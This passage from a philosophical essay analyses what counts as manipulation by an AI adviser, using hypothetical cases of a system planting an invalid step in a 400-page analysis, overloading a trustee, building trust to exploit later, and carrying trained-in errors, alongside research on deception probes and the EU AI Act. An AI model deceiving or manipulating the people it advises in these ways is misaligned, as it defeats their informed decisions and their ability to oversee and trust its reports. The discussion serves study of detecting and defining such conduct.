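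An investigator can look inside an AI system. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a feature such as deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic deception by the model Llama 3.3 70B, which included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from deceptive responses. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

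Such a probe would help Ana a great deal if it worked as well on single pages of her analysis. Out of 400 pages, it would wrongly flag about four, and it would have a 95% chance of flagging the page with the planted flaw. She has time to check four pages. If she picks them from the flagged pages and can recognise the flaw when she sees it, her chance of finding it rises from 1% to about 77%.

There are two reasons to doubt that the probe would do so well for Ana. First, it may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanies deception in the training examples. Second, separating honest from deceptive answers does not show that the model uses the pattern the probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose that an internal pattern should count as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used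 by the model in producing its output. The last requirement matters for Ana because a system that has identified a step as invalid will not rely on that step itself.

The other reason is that Ana's case is harder than most cases on which researchers have tested probes. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues assembled more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four models, varying the reason for lying and what the lie was about. The three detection techniques they tried systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. The planted flaw is a lie of that kind for Ana, because she would see nothing wrong in most of the analysis even if she had time to read it.

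Better detectors may solve these problems, but they would apply only one of the two standards. A perfect lie detector would not flag the trained-in error, because the system believes what it tells her. That is the correct result by Noggle's standard, but by Hanna's the detector may have missed a case of manipulation.

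## Manipulation as exploiting a vulnerability, and whether being outmatched is one

Mark's open threat to Carola and the overload case are hard to explain on the trickery account, since neither relies on a falsehood. On the vulnerability account, manipulation is finding a person's weakness and exploiting it, which is a natural description of both cases.

Rudinow proposed an early version of the vulnerability account in 1978. He first said that a manipulator tries to influence someone through deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then concluded that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a weakness he expects will make the target unable to resist. This reduced the definition to deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Because the weakness need only be supposed, a salesman who flatters a customer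 he thinks is vain is trying to manipulate her even if she isn't.

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) retells Rudinow's example of a man called Smith who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and suggest admitting him overnight. Smith has manipulated the police by making them believe that he is suicidal. The officer knows the plan, but Noggle says that Smith manipulated him too, by changing his situation rather than his state of mind. If the officer has a weakness, it is his position, since he can hardly turn away a man whom the police have just talked down from a tower.

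### Hidden influence

Rudinow listed deception separately from exploiting a weakness, so he did not have to decide whether a victim of deception must have a weakness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, say that deception also exploits a vulnerability, namely "lack of perfect information".

In their longer paper, they say that, strictly speaking, the only necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. They see exploiting a vulnerability as how a manipulator hides the influence, and think that targeting a particular person's vulnerabilities makes the manipulation more effective and more worrying. Their shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes exploitation sound like part of the definition, because it defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting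 their decision-making vulnerabilities".

Two of their examples show the difference. Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. This exploits people's need for time to decide whether to keep working, but drivers can see what is happening, so Susser and colleagues do not consider it obviously manipulative. A leaked Facebook document from 2017 reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure or worthless. Few of those teenagers would know why a particular advert had appeared just then. Facebook denies having done this, but Susser and colleagues think that if it did, it was undoubtedly manipulation.

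Susser and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of vulnerability. All human beings share "ontological" vulnerabilities because they have bodies, while "contingent" ones depend on a person's situation. These may be structural, arising from membership of a group that is poor or suffers discrimination, or individual, arising from someone's history, personality or habits. Structural and individual vulnerabilities can make each other worse. For example, people in a heavily policed neighbourhood leave more data about their personal weaknesses for others to use. Susser and colleagues focus mainly on contingent vulnerabilities because digital platforms can find and use them one person at a time. But they also count ordinary cognitive biases that nearly everyone has, such as the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate.

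Cass Sunstein, who helped coin the term "nudge", objects that it is hard to say which aspects of an influence have to be in the open. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not. People can make competent decisions without knowing every cause of them, as long as their ordinary assumptions are reliable, and the average smoker can guess why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden, because it would undermine an assumption smokers reasonably rely on.

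This test suits Ana's situation fairly well. She assumes the system advises her in good faith and sends her only what it would rely on itself. The planted flaw, the false simplification and the trust built for later use each undermine one of these assumptions, while the sound argument undermines neither. Overload is hidden influence as long as she mistakes the volume for thoroughness. The trained-in error is not manipulation on this view, because Susser and colleagues require that someone intend to hide the influence. They would probably count the argument chosen for effect as manipulation if the system concealed its reason for choosing it. In one of their examples, your friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about how fattening alcohol is. You agree you ought to drink less, and the articles may well be accurate, but Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you.

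Capability asymmetry does raise a problem for the test, because the test depends on which assumptions are usually reliable. If AI advisers planted flaws so often that everyone knew, Ana could no longer reasonably assume that hers was honest, and the next planted flaw would not undermine any reliable assumption. Susser and colleagues could reply that the flaw would still be hidden. But they also say that once we know someone is trying to influence us, we can take that into account and defend ourselves. A novice playing chess against a grandmaster knows there will be traps but not which moves to avoid. Likewise, if Ana knows that the system will use any argument that works, she can refuse to listen, but she can't correct for its influence while still using its advice.

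### Klenk's objections

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues against the vulnerability account that exploiting a vulnerability is a means of manipulation, not the criterion for it. Police officers sometimes use physical force, but you could not identify them by looking for people who use force. Similarly, manipulators may often exploit vulnerabilities, but that isn't what makes them manipulators.

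He adds that exploitation cannot be sufficient for manipulation even on Susser and colleagues' own account. Suppose a manager openly tells an employee that her career will suffer if she doesn't go along with his inappropriate wishes. He is exploiting her vulnerability, but because he hides nothing, they must say that he isn't manipulating her. Klenk observes that nobody has explicitly defended the claim that exploiting a vulnerability is enough for manipulation.

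A defender could take up that claim by defining vulnerability more strictly. The manager exploits the employee's need for a job, which is a fact about her circumstances. She may be thinking clearly when she concludes that she has to keep it. If manipulation has to exploit a weakness in *how someone decides*, the manager isn't manipulating her, and "coercion" is a better word for what he does. This definition would also mean that Smith doesn't manipulate the admitting officer, but that seems acceptable. Susser and colleagues would have to change their view to give this reply, because they count a person's material and economic circumstances among the things a manipulator can exploit.

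Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden, and collects several counterexamples in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, which comes from Gorin, a recovering alcoholic called Wilson is competing with Adams for a promotion. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. Eventually she relapses and loses the promotion. In an example of Klenk's own, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, notices more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

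Susser and colleagues deny that Gorin's example is manipulation. They argue that if Wilson could not resist the temptation, Adams coerced her, and if she could, she acted for bad reasons and the decision was her own. Neither description seems right. Adams made no threat, and it is strange to say that an addict who gives in to a craving has just been persuaded by a bad reason. Adams chose drink because of Wilson's addiction and would have tried something else on anyone else. So the example weakens the claim that manipulation is hidden, but it supports the idea that manipulation exploits a weakness.

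Another of Klenk's objections is less damaging than he thinks. He argues that if manipulation is hidden influence, a victim who happens to notice the influence was never manipulated, so whether a manipulator has done anything manipulative can depend on luck. The natural reply is that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but Klenk says that Susser and colleagues reject this. They do reserve "succeeded in manipulating" for cases in which the target stays unaware. But they also describe "attempted covertness" as central to manipulation, and their longer paper focuses on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. By that standard, a swindler whose victim notices the trick has still engaged in a manipulative practice.

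The defender must therefore either keep hiddenness as the criterion and explain away Wilson and Zaire, or make exploitation the criterion and say exactly what counts as a vulnerability and as exploiting one. Only the second option defines manipulation in terms of vulnerability. Klenk himself takes neither option and defines manipulation by how the influencer chose the means.

### Is being outmatched a vulnerability?

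Ana cannot tell the system's sound arguments from its unsound ones. One reason to call this a vulnerability is that it leaves her open to being misled, just as a man who can't read can be misled by whoever reads his contracts to him. It does not seem to matter that everyone else is in the same position, since everyone is vulnerable to bullets too. Susser and colleagues explicitly count the lack of perfect information as a vulnerability, although everyone lacks it. It would be odd to count a missing fact as a vulnerability but not an inability to follow an argument.

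On the other hand, a weakness is usually a failure to meet some standard. Being slower than a car doesn't make a runner weak. Ana reads carefully, knows her limits and gives the system's record the weight it deserves, so there may be nothing wrong with how she decides, even if the system out-reasons her. On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators exploit our capacity to act for reasons, so they may rely on people's strengths as much as their weaknesses. A con artist who pretends to collect for charity exploits generosity, which we should be reluctant to call a defect.

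Klenk raises a similar doubt about universal traits. He is replying to Wang's paper on FICO, the credit score that more than 90% of American lenders use. Wang argues that borrowers who know the score rewards paying bills on time come to see its rules as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is fair. On Wang's account, its operators exploit a vulnerability by disclosing how the score works. Klenk answers that treating norms as objective is a general human tendency and probably a useful one. He asks why other universal traits, such as our concern for one another, don't count as vulnerabilities if this one does.

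Both answers are defensible, and each causes trouble for the account.

### What "exploit" would have to mean

If being outmatched is a vulnerability, all seven of Ana's cases involve one, including the sound argument. The difference between manipulation and honest advice must then depend on whether the system exploits that vulnerability. Similarly, when a clerk describes a contract to the man who can't read, this would be manipulation only if the clerk exploits his inability to read.

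Defining exploitation of a weakness as simply making use of it is clearly too broad. By that definition, an honest clerk who accurately reads a contract aloud to a man who can't read is exploiting him, because the man signs on the clerk's word alone, which he would not do if he could read. Every doctor who prescribes a tablet would also be exploiting her patient.

We could ask instead whether the man would still have signed if he had been able to read the contract himself. He would have if the clerk was honest, but not if the clerk had left out a ruinous clause. This test works better for Ana. If she could check everything, she would still accept the sound argument but reject the one with the planted flaw. The test also needs a condition about purpose, because otherwise it would condemn doctors who make honest mistakes. The influencer must be counting on the weakness to make the influence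 succeed. With this condition, the test sensibly implies that the trained-in error is not manipulation, since the system is not counting on the person's weakness.

However, asking whether an argument would survive examination by someone able to check it is almost the same as asking whether the argument is sound. We would be classifying the planted flaw as a trick because the system knowingly sent a bad argument, as the trickery account does. Ana's vulnerability would explain why the trick worked but would not be part of the reason for calling it a trick. This test would not help an auditor either, since she would have to know what a perfect checker would conclude.

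Exploiting a weakness could mean using it to someone's disadvantage, but that definition seems too narrow. Klenk finds it plausible that exploitation involves harming people and not merely failing to benefit them. But suppose the clerk misreads the contract because he knows it is a good one that the man would foolishly refuse. Even though the man gains from signing, the clerk has surely manipulated him. Susser and colleagues agree that manipulation can leave its victim better off, as in their example of the articles about alcohol. If exploitation required a disadvantage, the system also wouldn't be manipulating Ana when it planted a flaw and the fund really should sell. Nobody could tell whether it had manipulated her until it was clear from the property market whether the sale was a mistake, which might take thirty years.

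The remaining proposal is that exploiting a weakness means using it in a way that the person could reasonably object to. The man could reasonably object to the clerk's well-meant lie, because he asked what the contract said, not what was good for him. Ana could object to the planted flaw even if the argument's conclusion is true. She could also object to the false simplification if nobody warned her that the story was false in detail. And she could object to a year of good advice that the system gave her only so that it could use her trust. But she could not reasonably object to the sound argument, because she wanted an adviser who reasoned better than she did.

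These are the verdicts that most people would give, but they depend partly on the word "reasonably", which the proposal doesn't explain. If the clerk charges three times the usual fee because the man can't go elsewhere, the man can reasonably object to how the clerk uses his illiteracy, but the clerk has overcharged him, not manipulated him. We could require that the objection concern the influence on his decision, but we would still need to know what makes such an objection reasonable, and the answer differs from case to case. The objection is reasonable in the case of the planted flaw because the system passed off a bad argument as a good one, and in the case of trust built for later use because the system concealed its purpose. If we say instead that the objection is reasonable because the influence is wrong, we have defined manipulation as a kind of wrongful influence, and Wood's warning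 against such definitions applies.

### If only biases, emotions and special circumstances count

If instead being outmatched is not a vulnerability, the account covers only cognitive biases, emotions such as fear and loneliness, and special circumstances such as grief or debt. This list is easier to apply, since psychologists know a good deal about biases and an investigator can look for tactics that use them. But the account would not count the planted flaw as manipulation, because the flaw exploits no bias or emotion and would mislead any human reasoner in Ana's position, however careful.

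This failure is serious because it gets worse as the system becomes more capable. A modestly capable system might need to frighten Ana or present the figures misleadingly, which would count as manipulation under this account. A system that can construct an argument with a flaw no human would find doesn't need to exploit her fears or biases. As the system became better able to mislead her, less of its influence would therefore count as manipulation, and experiments that target users' biases would also tend to miss this kind of influence.

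As the case is described, Ana doesn't trust the system more than its record warrants, so a defender would be wrong to say that she shows automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on machines. A better reply is to go back to Rudinow and list deception separately. That covers the planted flaw, the false simplification and the system that builds trust in bad faith. But the definition then joins two ideas with an "or" without explaining what makes both of them manipulation, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises to definitions that join trickery and pressure in this way. Cohen avoids the problem by treating the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities as one of several features that make an influence more or less manipulative. His view can count the planted flaw as manipulative, but mainly because of the other features.

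The table compares these options. The first three verdict columns apply if being outmatched is a vulnerability, and the last applies if it is not and deception is not on the list.

| Case | The system counts on her inability | It does so to someone's disadvantage | She could reasonably object | Only biases, emotions and circumstances count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | No | No | No |
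| Planted flaw | Yes | Only if the sale does harm | Yes | No |
| False simplification | Yes | No | Yes, without a warning | Only if the story plays on a bias |
| Argument chosen for effect | No | No | Disputed | Only if a bias or emotion is what moves her |
| Trained-in error | No | No | Perhaps, but mainly to the developer | Only if the argument plays on a bias |
| Trust built for later use | At the final claim, if it is false | At the final claim, if it does harm | Yes, from the start | No |
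| Overload | Yes | Only if her checking would have prevented harm | Yes | Yes |

People disagree about the argument chosen for effect here much as they did before. A system that chose a sound argument because it predicted the argument would persuade Ana was not relying on her inability to check it, but it may have been relying on something else about her. The argument would count as manipulation under the last column if the system predicted that she would respond to a mention of last year's losses because they still embarrass her, but not if it predicted that she would respond to a clear chart.

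The vulnerability account works best for overload. When Ana is worn out, she reasons worse than she does on an ordinary morning and so falls short of a clear standard, her own normal performance, whereas her reasoning is working as well as it ever does when she reads the planted flaw. This difference is a reason to count limited stamina as a vulnerability without counting being outmatched, even though both affect everybody and 400 pages of dense analysis would exhaust anyone. In overload, the system has also created the weakness that it uses.

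This gives the account an advantage over the trickery account, because overload counts as manipulation even if the system sincerely thinks Ana's checking is worthless. The system still wore her out to make her stop. Sending someone long documents isn't always manipulation, though. A lawyer who hands over ten thousand pages because a court ordered it may exhaust her opponent, but that isn't her purpose. It would be manipulation if she added another ten thousand so that her opponent would be too exhausted to find the page that matters.

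### The choice made in European law

The European Union's AI Act treats manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as separate offences. A regulation adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added new bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that it left the two older bans in Article 5(1) unchanged. Both of them cover selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it:

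- **Point (a)** concerns systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, whether to them or to others.
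- **Point (b)** concerns systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Again the aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

Point (b) is a narrow version of the vulnerability account. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), an earlier, wider draft would have banned exploiting vulnerabilities "including" known or predicted personality traits and physical or mental ability. A lawyer could have argued that someone outmatched by an AI system is vulnerable because of her mental ability, and the word "including" suggested that other vulnerabilities could count too. The final text has a closed list that omits both personality traits and physical or mental ability.

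The Act does not define "vulnerabilities". The law firm Holla, in *The AI Act explained*, recommends a broad reading that includes any cognitive, emotional or physical susceptibility that undermines a person's ability to make informed choices. Ana fits this description, but the ban still doesn't cover her, because the vulnerability has to be due to one of the listed causes. Being unable to follow 400 pages of analysis isn't a disability, and she isn't unusually old or young.

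The phrase most likely to cover her is "a specific social or economic situation". As a post on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) points out, other parts of the Act's preamble link vulnerability to dependency, as with people who depend on public benefits and migrants who depend on the authorities' decisions. Ana arguably depends on her adviser in a similar way. But if relying on a system that one cannot check were enough, most of the population would soon qualify, and the word "specific" would exclude hardly anyone. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udnytter særlige sårbarheder*, official guidance on this ban, likewise says that point (b) aims to protect vulnerable people and groups. It probably doesn't cover an average adult.

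The words "due to" may weaken point (b) even for the people it is meant to protect. An 80-year-old who falls for a crude scam may do so partly because of her age. But if an AI system deceives her with an argument that would have deceived her granddaughter just as easily, it is hard to say that her vulnerability was due to her age. The more a system outmatches people in general, the less often point (b) will apply to its persuasion.

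Point (a) is more useful to Ana because it doesn't require her to be vulnerable. Knowingly inserting an invalid step is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense, and harm to the pensioners counts as much as harm to her. A developer might argue that the system can't have impaired her ability to make an informed decision about the property, since she was never able to assess the analysis. One can reply that people also make informed decisions by relying on honest experts, and the planted flaw prevents her from doing so. If this reply is correct, point (a) can cover an average adult whom an AI system outmatches.

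But she does so only if harm is at least reasonably likely. If the fund really should sell, neither the planted flaw nor the false simplification is likely to do significant harm, so the Act probably permits both. It probably also permits overload if everything in the analysis is correct. These gaps are reasonable in a law that aims to prevent harm, but they mean that point (a) should not be read as a definition of manipulation. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so the Act probably also permits a sound argument that the system chose for its effect.

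The trained-in error is the most difficult case for point (a). The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it, but the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. If "purposefully" refers to a purpose of the developer or the system, an argument that neither knew to be bad does not qualify. If it is enough that training selected the technique because it won people's approval, the argument might qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) offer legal explanations and practical examples, but they cannot settle this question, because the Commission says they are not binding and that authoritative interpretation of the Act is a matter for the EU's Court of Justice.

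## Accounts that look at how the influence was chosen

In two of Ana's cases, the argument chosen for effect and the trained-in error, an argument reaches her because it was likely to persuade her, regardless of its quality. On the trickery account, the first case is not manipulation because the argument is sound. The second is not manipulation either if judged by the system's own standard, because the system has not detected any error. On the indifference account, both are manipulation because manipulation depends on why the influencer chose that way of influencing her.

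Klenk, who developed the account, defines manipulation as influence that is meant to work on the other person but is "not explained by the aim to reveal reasons" to her. The influence must have a goal, which excludes accidents such as the intimidating effect a very tall man has on strangers. The influencer must also not have chosen the means in order to reveal reasons. Suppose a company has to explain its algorithm to customers and decides to make videos. It isn't manipulating anyone if it chose videos because people learn more from them, but it is if it chose them to make itself popular, even if the videos turn out to be informative.

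The second condition concerns the influencer's choice of means, not their ultimate goal. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketer puts up a poster that sets out the real benefits of a new medicine. He can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about their lives. Similarly, the junior colleague who gives her manager good advice to win a promotion does not manipulate him, as long as she picks her arguments to show him what would be wise. If she would switch to flattery as soon as it worked better, she is a manipulator. Most people's motives are mixed, and Klenk tentatively suggests that revealing reasons need not be the influencer's main aim, but that this aim must be robust enough that they would choose the same means across a range of circumstances.

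The idea is older than the name. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, quotes Marcia Baron's remark that manipulativeness can reflect "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational", where "them" means other people. Claudia Mills's manipulator, who treats reasons as causal levers, is indifferent in much the same way. Gorin went furthest towards a definition. In Cohen's presentation of it, A manipulates B if A deliberately and without coercion gets B to do something, and one of the following is true:

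1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses means that do not reliably track reasons.

The third condition describes the false simplification almost exactly, and the second covers the man in Trust Me. But the second also seems to cover the marketer, who knows that some people have good reason to buy the medicine but is thinking about his sales. Klenk avoids this problem by looking only at how the influencer chose the means. Cohen objects to the fourth condition because a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either.

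### Function in place of intention

Klenk's definition mentions aims, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any. He replies that we can understand an aim as a function. A video site's "watch next" button has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not any engineer meant to trick them. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a short statement of the view, applies the same idea to website design, which can fulfil a function that no individual intended.

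Klenk's clearest example is automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps whichever sells most. The winner may be a roach motel, a design that makes it easy to sign up and hard to cancel. The site's owner wanted sales and never thought about how the page would get them, so it is hard to find an intention to trick anybody. But customers see this page instead of a more honest one because it sold more.

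The trained-in error has the same structure. Ana gets a faulty argument because arguments like it won approval in training. A doctor who relies on an out-of-date textbook also sincerely gives bad advice, but he chose his explanation to inform his patient. The indifference account therefore distinguishes the system from the doctor. The trickery account could not do so with either the system's own standard or an objective one.

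On this account, planting the invalid step is manipulative because an aim of revealing reasons could not explain it. In the overload case, the system uses volume to stop Ana checking, which is manipulative even if the system sincerely thinks her checking is worthless. During the year of accurate advice, the system picks each forecast for its effect on her trust, so the manipulation begins on the first day. The false simplification is manipulative because the system told that story to get her to the conclusion. If the system had instead chosen the story as the closest thing to the real reasons that Ana could follow, it would have been trying to show her something, and the story would not be manipulative. Mark's threat to hurt himself if Carola doesn't eat his lunch is also manipulation, even though she may be thinking clearly.

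Klenk's account has trouble with innocent influences that people don't choose in order to reveal reasons. Klenk rejects the continuum model because someone who dresses up for an interview isn't manipulating the interviewers. But the applicant probably picked the shirt because it makes a good impression, which looks like manipulation by Klenk's own definition. Perhaps a clean shirt reveals a reason, namely that the applicant takes the job seriously, but this is harder to say of cologne on a date. Klenk allows that lovers and parents often manipulate each other legitimately, so he could accept that the shirt and the cologne are manipulative and harmless. He could then no longer use the shirt as an objection to the continuum model.

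### If a system chooses everything for effect

A more serious false positive may arise when the influencer is a system trained on human approval. If that training explains why the system gave a faulty argument, it seems also to explain why it gave a sound one, and everything else it produces, including recipes and train times. Klenk sees the risk that generative AI will come out as "necessarily manipulative", and he says this would be no help at all because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

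One can reply that the reason training favoured a habit is different from what the habit does. Natural selection favours good hearts because animals that have them leave more offspring, but the function of a heart is to pump blood. Similarly, raters who can check an answer tend to approve of answers that lay out the real reasons, so training on their ratings may produce a system that looks for the real reasons and presents them. Ana would then receive this argument because the system has that habit, which it acquired through the raters' approval.

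This reply depends on whether the raters can check the answers. If they can, a habit of giving good reasons earns more approval than a habit of giving merely persuasive ones, but if they can't, the second habit earns at least as much. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that developers trained to summarise text by rewarding it with a learned model of human preferences. Eventually the training was selecting summaries because they scored highly on the model, even though people rated them poorly.

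So the same system may be innocent when it explains a sum to Ana and manipulative when it analyses thirty years of property returns. This result is sensible, and it means the account doesn't condemn everything. But Ana's sound argument is about the second kind of subject, where training gives the least assurance that the system was looking for reasons, and the argument's soundness doesn't settle whether it was.

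Klenk proposes testing for indifference by comparing what the influencer said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A discrepancy suggests indifference. But there is no discrepancy in the argument chosen for effect, since an honest adviser might have sent the same pages, so the test misses the case that the account handles best. A better test would change the circumstances. An auditor could take a question whose answer she already knows, give the system one sound argument and one flawed one, and tell it that trustees find the flawed one more convincing. If it switches to the flawed one, she has evidence that it chooses for effect.

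### Revealing reasons to someone who cannot take them in

On Klenk's account, an influence "reveals reasons" to a person if it makes her more likely to do what those reasons support *because* she recognises them. A picture or a display of feeling can do this as well as an argument. Ana will not recognise most of the reasons in the 400-page analysis whatever the system does. If the system knows this, it cannot be sending her the analysis in order to reveal those reasons, just as you cannot whistle to get the attention of a man you know is deaf. The sound argument then seems to be manipulation, though it would not be if the system had overestimated her.

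In an early version of the account, Klenk holds that an influencer manipulates someone if either of two claims is false. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to that person. The second is that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to them. The second claim is false of the sound argument and of any honest lesson that goes over a pupil's head, so the account counts both as manipulation. Klenk added this claim because of Mr Spock. If people can reach Spock only through written proofs, and proofs always reveal reasons to him, the first claim can never be false, so on that claim alone nobody could manipulate him. But the second claim is also true of every proof sent to Spock, so adding it doesn't solve the problem.

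He later adopted a narrow reading on which only the influencer's motives count. A failed attempt to reveal reasons is then not manipulative, just as someone who tries to deceive is not honest even if the other person ends up believing the truth. This reading excuses the teacher, who was trying to reveal reasons, but not a system that knows that trying would be pointless.

Sending a valid argument to someone who can't follow it can still be manipulative. Cohen describes a speaker who manipulates his listener with a valid formal proof, expecting him to get lost and to be too embarrassed to admit it, even to himself. Ana's system also sends a valid argument that it knows she can't follow, so the account needs a way to distinguish the two cases.

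The best candidate is what the adviser gives Ana besides the analysis. Klenk's definition doesn't require the reasons to be first-order. An honest system could begin with a page telling her that she won't be able to check most of the analysis. On the same page, it could state how often its long-range property forecasts have been right, how confident it is in this one, which assumptions would make the argument fail if they were false, and what its developer stands to gain from the sale. Ana can weigh all of that, so if she defers, she does so for reasons she recognises. She can also test the confidence figures over time, since about 140 of every 200 forecasts that the system rates at 70% should come true. The fund can still give the other 400 pages to somebody better able to check them.

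A page like this distinguishes the honest adviser from the man with the proof, who relies on his listener not admitting to being lost. It doesn't excuse the planted flaw, because the system still didn't choose the invalid step in order to show Ana reasons. If the system were building trust to use later, the figures on the page would all be correct and only the statement of interests would be false, since the system would have to leave out why it had been so careful to be right. So the disclosure has to include the system's purposes, which Ana is least able to verify. A system might also write the whole page for effect, because candour about one's limits can be very persuasive. The page would then be manipulative by Klenk's definition, however accurate it was. Disclosing second-order reasons therefore gives an honest system a standard it can meet, but Ana still can't tell from the disclosure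 whether a system is honest.

### What Ana would endorse with more information

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, by contrast, leaves out the influencer's motives. He argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also wants stricter standards for AI than for people. We can tolerate some salesmanship from one another because we expect it and because humans are roughly equal in persuasive ability, but neither is necessarily true of AI.

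On his definition, someone is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a choice if she "has been presented with all available information that is relevant" to it and has had "time for deliberation that is adequate relative to the difficulty" of the choice. Available information means information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. A statement is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. It is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from what she would endorse under them. She endorses a behaviour or belief if, under those conditions, she would judge it appropriate for herself in her actual circumstances. Suppose Ana would have kept the property if the system had said nothing. The system manipulates her if what it says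 tends to make her sell, and she would think selling the worse option once she had the information and the time.

These conditions give the person more information and time but no more reasoning ability. Tarsney doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions from the records available to her, or that she deliberates rationally. He wants researchers to be able to put real people in something close to these conditions and see what they decide. He also fears that if the standard were perfect rationality, somebody would have to say what is rational, which would invite developers and regulators to steer people towards their own opinions.

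The definition works well for a trustee who is merely busy. If four pages take Ana a day to check, the whole analysis would take her a hundred days, and if she had those days, as the definition supposes, she would usually recognize a bad argument for a bad sale. Under capability asymmetry the extra time doesn't help, because she could read every page and still not see which step is invalid. Her choice would then depend on how she judges the system's record. If she would still think it wise to defer, the planted flaw doesn't count as manipulative, because it leads her to the choice she would endorse. If she would trust her own judgment and keep the property because she still couldn't follow the case for selling, the *sound* argument counts as manipulative, as would any advice better than her own best thinking.

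The false simplification differs a little because Ana can follow the story. With time and public records she could find out its details are false, so it is deceptive about, say, the cause of falling office rents. Whether it is manipulative still depends on whether she would endorse the sale.

Someone might amend the definition to imagine an Ana who can also reason as well as the system. She would spot the invalid step, but she would also know whether the fund should sell, and the definition of manipulation concerns that choice. If the fund should sell, the planted flaw moved the real Ana toward the right choice and did not manipulate her. The sound argument and the flawed version lead to the same sale, so the amended account judges them alike, however able we imagine her to be. It can only call the planted flaw deceptive about whether this analysis supports selling. Similarly, it treats the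 false simplification as deceptive about rents but not about the sale. This is hard to reconcile with Tarsney's opposition to AI paternalism, since a paternalist would tell just this kind of lie to get people to do what they would endorse on reflection.

The amendment also gives up the original's main practical advantage, because nobody can make a trustee as clever as the system. Tarsney's own proposals suggest a compromise, in which "defensive" AI systems annotate what other systems say with criticism and context. Ana may be unable to find an invalid step but quite able to understand it once a critic points to it, so the criticism would give her some of the information she lacks the ability to work out herself. Tarsney thinks critics have a natural advantage, because a liar has to keep his story consistent, and because even great intellects have often failed to persuade. Plato, for example,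 could not get the Syracusans to adopt the constitution of the *Republic*. But Plato was only somewhat cleverer than the Syracusans, so his failure is weak evidence about a much larger gap. And if no available critic can find the flaw, the information Ana needs still isn't available to humanity.

Berger's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* criticises Tarsney's definition of deception for ignoring what happens inside the system. Berger argues that the definition covers simpler, less dangerous forms of deception as well as strategic ones, and gives researchers little idea of which internal mechanisms to look for. Berger would require that the system, in some minimal sense, believe a claim to be false, want the person to believe it, and act as it does for that reason. The sense is minimal enough that even a thermostat has very limited beliefs and desires.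 This requirement restores the difference between the planted flaw and the trained-in error by returning to something very like the trickery account.

### Joining the criteria together

Since each account misses something, it is tempting to use several at once. Kenton and colleagues do this for language agents, by which they mean AI systems that act only by producing text. They call an agent's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, as a result of any of these causes:

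- the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed;
- she has adopted a faulty mental state;
- she is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

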